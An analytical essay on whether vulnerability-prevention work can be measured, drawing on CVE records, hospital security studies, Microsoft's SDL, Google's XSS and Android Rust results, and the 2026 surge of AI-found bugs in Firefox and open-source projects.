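In February 2024, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced a report with two main recommendations (*ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort*, 2024). The report recommended that software makers prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities, particularly by using memory-safe languages, and that researchers develop better ways to measure software security.

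The report argued that incentives had to favour long-term investment, and that this required empirical measures of a program's security. SecurityWeek's *US Gov Says Software Measurability is ‘Hardest Problem to Solve’* quotes its warning that counting known vulnerabilities was "insufficient" and might be a poor guide to future threats. But the report also asked software makers to publish more complete and timely CVE records. Better records can help measure prevention if they name the type of flaw. CISA needed such labels to calculate its 41.5% figure, and a company would need them to calculate its type recidivism.

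CISA's later work has concentrated on these records. In September 2026 the agency published a plan for a "Quality Era" of the CVE programme. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes the plan, which covers governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. By then the programme had published over 67,000 new CVEs that year.

Some specialists doubted that it would change much. Tom Alrich, who leads a project on software identifiers, objected that a growing share of CVE records did not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not share the results. She also wanted CISA to explain why it had chosen those measures, in case they were just the easiest ones. Better CVE records would still cover only the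 vulnerabilities that somebody had found.

### Hospitals that invested before a breach

Hospital data allow a more direct comparison of early and late spending. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, studied US healthcare because laws required organisations to disclose breaches and detailed data on their security investments were available. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). It distinguished investments hospitals made before a breach from those they made in response to one.

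Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment was associated with a lower rate of security failures than reactive investment. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors are associated with the rate of failures over time. Proactive investment was also more cost-effective once they included the costs of security programmes and breach disclosure.

This counts against a general policy of waiting for a breach, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned to invest before or after one. A hospital that invests after a breach has already had attackers get in or staff lose data, so it may have had weaker security or more attractive data from the start. Hospitals that invested early may also have had more competent managers, who would have reduced breaches in other ways.

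"Proactive" here describes when a hospital invested, not what it bought, so the study supports early investment more than it supports redesign over patching.

Kwon and Johnson found that outside pressure weakened the association between proactive investment and better security, and they conclude that voluntary investments had more impact than forced ones. Hospitals that act only because a law requires it may choose practices that satisfy an inspector over those that would help most. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) also found reason to distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices in substance from those that adopt them symbolically. A new compulsory measure might therefore not close the legibility gap, since hospitals could learn to satisfy that measure too.

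### Other reasons for thin spending on prevention

Organisations may neglect prevention for reasons that have nothing to do with metrics. Each explanation predicts that a different change would lead to more prevention:

| Explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Managers can't see what prevention achieved | A credible measure of prevention |
| Old code is expensive to replace | A new project or a cheaper way to convert code |
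| Safer methods make software too slow | Faster methods or hardware |
| Developers lack the right tools | A practical safe language or library |
| Buyers can't judge security | A label that buyers trust |
| The harm falls on others | Liability for the software maker |

Old code is a serious obstacle, as CISA and its partner agencies accept in their advice on memory-safe languages. CISA's figures on recurring flaws can't show how often old code prevents a change, because they don't separate flaws in old code from flaws in recent code. If old code were the main problem, companies would neglect prevention much less in new projects than in existing ones.

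Missing tools and slow performance explain some classes of flaw better than others. Before Rust's first stable release in 2015, most memory-safe languages relied on automatic memory management, which could be too slow or unpredictable for an operating system. But developers have long been able to prevent most SQL injection by sending the database command separately from the user's data, usually with little effect on speed. Zorz reports that injection remains among the flaws that attackers exploit most. Three of today's ten most common types of flaw would also have met a 2007 definition of "unforgivable", which required a well-documented mistake with an obvious line of attack. Lack of knowledge or technology is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

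Shortages of skilled people may matter as well, and a better metric wouldn't fix them even if it helped a manager win a budget. Some CISOs told Moore and colleagues that senior managers supported their plans but doubted that the team could hire enough people to carry them out. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the US, and found that firms still faced limited resources, talent shortages and cultural resistance.

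The evidence on whether buyers can judge quality is mixed. In the interviews by Moore and colleagues, 85% of CISOs said they had enough information to choose between security products. They relied on analysts' reports, trials and advice from peers. But they could test a security product for a specific purpose, whereas the number of undiscovered flaws in an operating system is much harder to assess. Their confidence may also have been misplaced, since 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security but only 7% thought the same of their peers.

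If buyers can't recognise careful design, a manager who knows exactly how many vulnerabilities a redesign would prevent might still reject it because customers would not pay more. A reliable certificate might solve this problem, but an internal dashboard would not.

Companies may also spend too little because other people bear the losses. Zabierek and Lord argue that the software market rewards speed over customer safety and leaves users with the consequences. Kwon and Johnson's results partly support this kind of explanation. They found that proactive investment had a greater benefit at the level of whole states, which they interpret as a sign that one hospital's security helps others. If so, a hospital that counted only its own benefit would invest too little, even if it could measure that benefit perfectly.

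The dispute over the pledge also fits this explanation. If companies' main problem had been proving that they prevented bugs well, some should have welcomed firmer commitments that distinguished them from careless competitors. Their resistance suggests that cost or fear of regulation mattered too, although a company can object to a government rule and still value prevention.

These records separate some of the explanations for particular classes, but they don't isolate the effect of metrics. The strongest sign that visibility affects spending is that breaches and live demonstrations helped CISOs obtain money. But a demonstration also gives managers new information about the risk, so paying after seeing one may be sensible. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Kwon and Johnson compared similar teams with different metrics. A large software company could do so by adding a measure of repeated vulnerability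 types to the dashboards of a randomly chosen half of its teams, then recording how much time each team spent on redesign. If the teams had similar code, tools and customers, any lasting difference would be much harder to attribute to the other explanations.

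## Deployed software in which the effect of prevention was measured

To show that it prevented vulnerabilities, a company has to estimate how many it would otherwise have had. To estimate this, Microsoft compared new versions of its products with older ones. Google compared code that used safer interfaces with code that didn't, and in Android it compared memory errors with other flaws. Most of the figures come from the companies' own staff, who had data that outsiders lacked but also an interest in good results.

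### Microsoft's product versions

In early 2002, Microsoft ran "security pushes", short periods in which product teams concentrated on working out how attackers might approach a product (*threat modelling*), reviewing its code and testing it. It then made this work a mandatory process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), with yearly training and a final security review before release. According to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Windows Server 2003 was the company's first operating system to go through large parts of the process.

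Microsoft compared new products with their predecessors over the same length of time after release:

| Products | Measure | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | Security bulletins, first year | 62 | 24 | −61% |
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | Vulnerabilities, first 2.5 years | 84 | 49 | −42% |
| Windows XP and Vista | Vulnerabilities fixed, first year | 68 | 36 | −47% |
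| Windows XP and Vista | Known vulnerabilities not fixed, first year | 54 | 30 | −44% |
| Windows XP and Vista | Days with updates, first year | 26 | 9 | −65% |

The first row repeats the figures that Chess cited. The second comes from Microsoft, and the rest come from Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*.

Chance is unlikely to explain these falls. If the discoveries were independent of one another, the 95% range for the 42% fall would be about 17% to 59%. An interview published by Microsoft reported a larger fall for Server 2003, which had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. That figure may be larger because the advantage shrank with time, or because the SDL worked better against serious flaws.

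Other changes could have helped, though. In Channel Insider's *Microsoft Reports Vista Less Prone to Vulnerabilities*, a Microsoft engineer said that Vista included all the patches from XP's service packs, so it would probably have had fewer flaws than the original XP even if Microsoft had kept its old process. Companies were also slow to switch to Vista, as an analyst at the research firm Gartner told Computerworld, which gave attackers less reason to study it. The same analyst still called Vista a major improvement. The fall in update days is the weakest evidence, because Microsoft had moved to monthly releases in the meantime.

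For two other products, SQL Server and Exchange, Microsoft compared the security bulletins issued in equal periods before and after a service pack that followed a security push. Each period was 24 months for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange. This avoids comparing different products, but software can also become more secure as it ages. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, studied 22 years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system and nine years of vulnerabilities in Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although their current developers did not necessarily write more secure code. SQL Server might therefore have needed fewer bulletins in the second period even without a security push.

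Two outside security researchers provided some support. David Litchfield, who compared SQL Server with Oracle's database, credited the SDL for SQL Server's very low flaw count since 2002. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes him as saying that Microsoft applied lessons from past flaws to later development, while Oracle kept "making the same basic mistakes". Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites fuzz tests by Dan Kaminsky that found significantly fewer vulnerabilities. Fuzz tests can be better evidence than bug reports because a tester can search each version equally hard.

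It is therefore reasonable to think that fewer flaws reached Microsoft's customers, but the totals can't be used to separate the effect of prevention from that of testing before release. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process, and warned that bug counts understate its value because much of its effect is to keep flaws from being created. The team based that ranking on its members' experience, so the legibility gap remained even at a company that was measuring its results.

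### Script injection at Google

Google's work on script injection isolates the effect of prevention better, because it changed one identifiable thing. Suppose a website displays whatever a visitor searched for. An attacker can make a link whose search term is program code. If the site inserts the term into the page without making it safe, the browser of anyone who follows the link runs the code as if it came from the site, and the code can read the visitor's private data. Security specialists call this *cross-site scripting*, or XSS.

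Developers can prevent each case by treating the search term as plain text, but a large application may have hundreds or thousands of routes by which outside text reaches a page. A reviewer has to trace every route, sometimes through servers and databases. According to *Securing the Tangled Web*, an account of Google's early work on the problem, reviews and tests may find most of these flaws. But nobody can be confident that they have found them all.

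Wang, Bangert and Kern describe in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* how Google changed the interfaces instead. The compiler, which prepares code for use, rejects any direct use of the browser commands that can run injected code. Developers have to use replacements that accept only special types of value, such as "SafeHtml", which only a small set of approved functions can create. One such function might strip executable code from a visitor's text. Security experts can then check these functions closely instead of tracing every route through every application.

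Google made the checks compulsory for its JavaScript code in early 2018. Wang and colleagues considered a fine-grained controlled experiment extremely difficult at that scale, so they used flaw reports from outside researchers. In one heavily developed product, these researchers reported ten XSS flaws in the browser code in the year before adoption, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as ten and one would occur about 1% of the time. But Google chose this product as an example, and its team followed the rules strictly, so the result may not be typical.

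The company-wide evidence helps with this problem. XSS in browser code made up a steadily smaller share of serious outside reports after 2018. Other security measures could have caused that, so Wang and colleagues also looked at where the remaining flaws were. A growing proportion came from old code that was exempt from the new rules, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. An invented example shows why this matters:

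| XSS reports in a year | At the start | If people search half as much | If new code becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new code | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| From old code | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share from old code | 50% | 50% | 83% |

At Google, old code's share of reported flaws rose, as it would if new code had become safer. If researchers had searched less across the whole company, reports of flaws in both old and new code would have fallen and the shares would have stayed the same. Old code served as a rough comparison group because the same outside researchers could earn rewards for flaws in either. They may have searched old code more as new code became less rewarding to search, so the exact shares are hard to interpret.

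Later figures are consistent with this. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that around 2014, Google found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. A decade later, the annual total for all applications built on its hardened frameworks was in the low single digits, and researchers had never reported an XSS flaw in the web version of Google Photos. For scale, Weichselbaum (2023) counted 1,376 user-facing Google applications, though not all of them used those frameworks.

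Google also helped develop a browser feature called Trusted Types, which enforces similar rules while a page runs. PortSwigger, a web security company, reported that Google had applied it to more than 130 services in two years, and Google observed no XSS in the browser code of the applications it had moved to Trusted Types. If 130 services each went a year without a report, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one report per 43 services a year.

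An absence of reports is more informative when people have a strong reason to look. A Google engineer said in Conffab's *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types* that XSS accounted for more than a third of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018, so researchers knew that it paid well. Microsoft (2026) still described XSS as one of the most frequently reported web vulnerabilities, and blamed defences that deal with symptoms rather than causes.

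The new rules seem to have taken relatively little effort to adopt. By the end of 2020, Google had exempted less than 1% of its more than a million JavaScript files. In the first five months of large-scale adoption, developers requested fewer than eight exemptions a week, while the company's developers submitted roughly 10,000 changes involving JavaScript each week. But Google already kept nearly all its code in one place, compiled it with the same tools and required reviews. Wang and colleagues expect adoption to take more effort in organisations without these arrangements. A determined developer could also get round the compiler's checks, and the approved functions could contain a mistake.

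### Memory errors in Android

Android's developers faced a harder task, because they could not make millions of lines of C and C++ safe by changing an interface. From around 2019, they began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, including Java, Kotlin and Rust, and mostly left the old code in place. Memory errors then became a much smaller part of Android's vulnerabilities:

| | Memory errors' share | Memory errors | Other vulnerabilities, calculated |
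|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | about 70 |
| 2024 | 24% | about 36 | about 114 |
| 2025 | below 20% | – | – |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). The 2024 figures come from Google, which had counted 27 memory errors by September 2024 and extrapolated to the full year. Vander Stoep (2025) gave the 2025 share in *Rust in Android* shortly before the year ended.

A flaw type's share of all flaws found is less sensitive to search effort than its count. If extra searching doubles the number of flaws found of every type, each type's share stays the same. In 2023, when Android received unusually many reports, the number of memory errors rose slightly while their share continued to fall.

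But memory errors' share of the total also depends on the number of other vulnerabilities, which the published figures imply rose from about 70 to 114. If that number had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the 2024 total, so about 10 points of the 52-point fall came from the growth in other flaws. That growth could have happened because there was more code, or because researchers turned to other flaws when memory errors became harder to find. The fall in the number of memory errors, from 223 to about 36, is therefore also important evidence.

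Google's decisions about which reports to accept also affect the count. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, describes checking reports to Google against the software it later shipped. In eight cases, Google had closed the report as a duplicate or as not a vulnerability and then fixed the code. Li-Yates is in a dispute with Google over rewards, and some of the reports may really have been duplicates. Such decisions would distort the trend in Android's memory errors only if Google became stricter or more lenient over time. They would distort memory errors' share of all vulnerabilities only if Google treated reports of memory errors differently from other reports.

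The number of vulnerabilities fixed can vary widely from month to month. Android's updates fixed 25 in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*), although Android's code can't have become almost nine times worse in a month. These totals also don't show what share of the vulnerabilities were memory errors. If a fifth of November's were, there would have been about 43, more than Google's estimate for all of 2024, even though the share would have barely changed since 2025.

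### Why old code can stay

Google explains the fall by how long vulnerabilities last. A vulnerability's *lifetime* is the time from when a developer introduces it until someone fixes it. If each vulnerability has the same chance of being fixed in any year, the proportion that remains after t years is e^(−t/L), where L is the mean lifetime. With the 2.5-year mean used in Google's simulation, e^(−2), or 13.5%, would remain after five years, so the code would have 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than when it was new.

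The result depends heavily on the mean lifetime. Google also gives a factor of 3.4, based on lifetimes in open-source projects, which corresponds to a mean of about 4.1 years. A mean of eight years would give a factor of only 1.9.

An invented example shows why a company might change only its new code. Suppose developers introduce 100 memory errors a year and the mean lifetime is 2.5 years. The number of undiscovered errors settles at 250, with 100 fixed each year. The developers then write all new code in a language that prevents these errors, and leave the old code alone apart from fixes:

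| Years after the change | Undiscovered memory errors | Rate of fixes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 |
| 1 | 168 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 92 | 37 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 |

The team gets most of the benefit without rewriting anything. Finding and fixing bugs still matters, because the old errors would otherwise remain.

This mechanism alone probably can't explain all of Android's improvement. The number of memory errors fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024. Even if new memory errors had declined steadily from their 2019 rate to zero over that period, the model would predict a fall of only 57%, starting from the same balance as in the example. In reality, Android kept gaining new C++ code, and Google's own Android developers added much more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022.

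Something besides new languages must have contributed to the 84%, unless vulnerability lifetimes in Android were much shorter than 2.5 years. Google also found that the results were better than its simulation had predicted, and suggested that its work to make the remaining unsafe code safer might be responsible. The 84% therefore measures the effect of a whole programme of security work, not just of new languages.

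The lifetimes come only from vulnerabilities that somebody found. A flaw that current tools can't detect has no recorded lifetime, so old code may seem to have fewer flaws than it does. Some flaws last much longer than the average, such as the PHP flaw of 2026, whose history began with a related bug in 2004. If a new tool exposes many old flaws at once, the measured lifetimes will rise.

### One bug in five million lines

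Vander Stoep also described a more than thousandfold reduction in the density of memory vulnerabilities in Rust compared with C and C++. Android's developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was close to 1,000 per million.

The single bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that handles images. It was in code developers had marked as unsafe, as they do for tasks the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds some blocks of memory with pages that a program may not touch. On devices that used Scudo, the overflow therefore caused a crash, and an attacker could not have exploited it.

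Although Google fixed the bug before any public release, it assigned an identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the patch would get priority and staff could track it. The investigation found that the crash reports had not clearly identified an overflow, which had slowed the response. Google corrected the reports and began preparing new training on unsafe code.

One event is little data, but it still limits the plausible rate. If bugs occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025, where the chance of finding at least one bug would be only 2.5%, to 5.57, where the chance of finding one or none would be only 2.5%. Dividing by 5 million lines gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. The historical C and C++ figure is about 900 times higher than even the top of this range.

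A bigger concern is that the two kinds of code may not be comparable. People have studied Android's C and C++ for many years, while much of its Rust is recent. If vulnerabilities have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, people would have found only 33% of those in one-year-old code and 55% of those in two-year-old code. The Rust code may also do less dangerous work. Shi and colleagues found that vulnerability density in Firefox was almost ten times that in OpenBSD, so density can differ greatly between programs for reasons other than a recent change of language.

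These objections weaken the claim but don't overturn it. If people have found only a third of the Rust vulnerabilities, and equally risky Rust code would have ten times as many, the estimate rises from 1.1 to about 33 per million lines. That is still about one-thirtieth of the figure for C and C++. For Rust to be as dangerous as C and C++, the 5 million lines of Rust would need to contain about 5,000 memory vulnerabilities, of which developers had found one.

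Android's unsafe Rust provides another comparison with C and C++. About 200,000 lines, or 4% of Android's Rust, are in unsafe blocks. At the historical density of memory vulnerabilities in C and C++, those lines would contain about 200, but developers have found far fewer. Vander Stoep suggests that this may be partly due to extra scrutiny and to the checks that Rust still makes inside unsafe blocks.

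The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because Google describes the figure of 1,000 only as historical. A fairer comparison would take Rust and C++ components of the same age that do similar work, search both with the same tools and budget, and use the same rule for counting flaws found before release. That might produce a ratio well below 1,000, but the evidence for a large reduction is strong, especially since Rust's compiler gives a clear reason to expect one.

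### Benefits that managers could already see

Android's most useful evidence for a manager may have nothing to do with vulnerabilities. Companies already track how long colleagues take to review a change to the code and how often they have to withdraw it after problems appear, which is called a *rollback*. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ on these measures:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
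|---|---|
| Rollback rate, medium and large changes | About four times lower |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions, changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |

Google included only changes by its own Android developers, many of whom worked in both Rust and C++, and grouped the changes by size. Rust code does slightly more per line, so comparing changes of similar size should, if anything, favour C++.

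Google did not assign the languages at random, however. Developers may choose Rust for new components, while many C++ changes involve old code that is easier to break. Early users of Rust may also have been more skilled or enthusiastic, but Rust's rollback rate kept falling as adoption grew, which counts against that explanation. Comparing the same developers' work in both languages on equally new components would be more convincing. The published ratios also don't show how many hours Google saved, because a fourfold reduction saves much less time if rollbacks are rare.

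Every code change provides data on measures such as review time and rework, so a manager can compare results after a few months. A fall in vulnerabilities may take years to appear and has several possible explanations. In Repenning and Sterman's model, people abandon improvement efforts partly because performance gets worse before it gets better. If a safer language soon reduces rework, a team has a reason to keep using it even when nobody credits it with preventing attacks.

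Vander Stoep says that Android adopted Rust for security and that the effect on software delivery was the biggest surprise. Google had earlier attributed its shift towards memory-safe languages to the growing cost and complexity of dealing with memory vulnerabilities. Its bounty payments for XSS were also a visible cost. In both cases, records of past vulnerabilities helped identify a class worth preventing, so per-bug metrics can support prevention when managers use them to find recurring costs rather than to reward fixes.

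Other kinds of prevention may not have this early benefit. Microsoft's security pushes significantly affected product teams' schedules and resources, and they would have been much harder without active support from top management.

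## The surge in AI-found bugs in 2026

In 2026, AI models made it much cheaper to search software for vulnerabilities. Developers had written most of the searched code in earlier years, so the jump in bugs found mainly reflects more searching, not worse programming. The surge is therefore close to a natural experiment on how search effort affects bug counts.

### Firefox before and after

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025. Early in 2026 it began working with the AI company Anthropic. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's announcement,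 quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

| | Vulnerabilities | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in all of 2025, from every source | 258 | A little over 70 |
| Found by Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| Found by Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |

One search found about two and a half times as many high-severity bugs as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is inferred from Ben Asher and colleagues' remark that 14 bugs were almost a fifth of it, and the severity ratings for the search's 271 bugs come from daily.dev's *behind the scenes hardening firefox with claude mythos preview*. Counting all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about twenty times its monthly average for 2025.

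Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The steady counts of 2025 therefore mostly measured how much searching people could do.

Together, the two AI searches give a rough minimum for how many vulnerabilities existed when Opus searched, which could not have been estimated from the 22 it found alone. Most of the 271 bugs found later were probably already present, because the searches were only two versions apart. If all of them were, Opus faced at least 293 vulnerabilities and found at most 7.5% of them.

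Between the searches, Mozilla switched models and also built software that let the models write and run test cases, which confirmed real bugs and ruled out false ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview itself. The 2025 count is still a poor measure of how many bugs the code had, because the number found depends on the tools as well as the model.

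Changes in method alone can greatly increase the number of bugs that AI finds. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University found about 300 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. They found about 600 when they gave the models better workflows, and about 1,000 after they also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. By then, they could no longer write reports and propose fixes fast enough to keep up.

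It is less clear how many bugs remain. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". But by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The drop from 271 to 81 could mean fewer bugs remain or OpenAI searched less, and some of the 81 may be in newer code. Running the same model with the same budget on each new version would help distinguish these explanations.

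Firefox's CVE totals aren't conclusive evidence about the surge, because Mozilla has changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under one CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each. They also point out that vendors don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves.

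### From candidate to patch

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview before such models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Partners often fix their own products privately, so outsiders can see little of that work. They can see more of Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

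The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches of all severities.

| | May, high or critical | May, all severities | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
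| Valid | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The ratings in the first column are partly the model's own. When people checked 1,752 of the candidates it had rated high or critical, they found that 91% were real vulnerabilities but only 62% were high or critical. The rows are also not strict subsets of one another, because at maintainers' request Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without any human check, and these count as reported but not as assessed.

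As of May, maintainers had patched 14% of the high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic offered three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some had probably fixed bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic missed those patches. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, although a high- or critical-severity bug took only two weeks to patch on average.

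The November figures show that the first reason, maintainers' 90 days, can't be the main explanation. By late August, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for that group, over 900 of those reports would still have had no known patch, though some were probably false alarms or duplicates. Between May and November, the number of reports rose by about 3,500, more than six times the increase in known patches (about 530).

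Companies that fix their own code can move faster than open-source projects. Anthropic said that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the slower pace of open-source fixes largely to reliance on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a harsher reading of the same dashboard, putting the number of fixes at only 217, with just 15 added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the discrepancy to different definitions. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported bug for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but VulnCheck is right that, by either count,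 bugs have been found faster than they have been fixed.

VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, which lowered several totals in November. The jump is therefore better evidence of a change in bookkeeping than of how many bugs remain.

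VulnCheck's evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more troubling. A newer Anthropic service sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. Of 34 such reports to curl, the maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. The dashboard's 94% rate of valid findings covers only the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms had reviewed, so it excludes reports like these. It also counts as valid any real bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

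Someone has to do this checking before anyone can fix a bug. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck, and the new service moves that work to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified serious reports. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, citing an "avalanche".

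### Disclosures and attacks

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, by Google threat researchers Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, analyses disclosures and attacks up to August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that monthly disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025.

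Most of the extra attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Attacks on patched, publicly known flaws, calculated by subtracting zero-days from the totals, rose from 2.5 a month in 2025 to seven in 2026. *Zero-days*, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose from eight a month to 11, though there were 22 in August. The researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed. If so, each fix also helps attackers target people who haven't installed it, and a record number of fixes can leave those people in more danger than before.

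Disclosure totals remain a poor guide to danger. Many of the year's disclosures came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Exploitation counts also differ between sources. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, several times Google's monthly rate, so it makes sense to compare trends only within one source.

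In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that this rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for all vulnerabilities. For Glasswing alone, VulnCheck counted one exploited flaw among 126 CVEs in July and two among 442 in November.

The rate may be low because most of the bugs never interested attackers, so fixing them achieved little, or because defenders fixed them in time, which would be a success. Google's data count somewhat against the bugs being trivial, since 50% of the AI-found bugs it identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google attributes much of that difference to researchers pointing AI at critical systems. Many of the bugs were also recent, so attackers had had little time to use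 them. Among the flaws that VulnCheck knew to be exploited, the median delay after the CVE appeared was 80 days.

### Whether cheap discovery helps or displaces prevention

Much of the publicity about the surge has been bug counts. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) repeated a social media comment that 3% of all critical security bugs ever recorded had been found in the past month. These counts are per-bug metrics on a larger scale, and they could draw money towards patching for the same reasons as before. Anthropic advised developers to shorten their patch cycles, and the US government set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate discovery and fixes. Anthropic also recommended safer default settings and multifactor authentication, which help even when a patch is late.

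The clearest budget figure comes from Firefox, whose team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). If the team's size hasn't changed, about a sixth of its work has shifted to fixing security flaws. Firefox may be safer if the engineers would otherwise have built new features, but if they gave up redesign work that prevents flaws, the team could be entering the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described.

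Spending more on repair can also be the right response. Once attackers can find bugs as easily as defenders, an old bug is more likely to cause harm, so fixing it is worth more. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, argued that AI was improving fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before attackers used them. A temporary rise in repair would be consistent with that view. But if repair's share stayed near 27% after the old bugs were gone, that would suggest developers were creating new bugs as fast as they fixed them.

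Others expect the same tools to stop bugs from reaching users. Anthropic predicts that developers will catch bugs before deployment. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI search for vulnerabilities to become part of development and make code harder to exploit, after a risky transition. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET goes further in WeLiveSecurity and imagines virtually flaw-free software, but concedes that this may be misplaced optimism.

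Developers who search for bugs before release still create them, so searching isn't prevention in the sense used here. Users get much the same benefit, since there is nothing to exploit and no patch to install. Like prevention, searching before release normally leaves no CVE. But it protects only against bugs that today's tools can find, and Opus missed hundreds of vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found soon afterwards. A language that rules out a type of memory error still protects against it if attackers have better tools next year.

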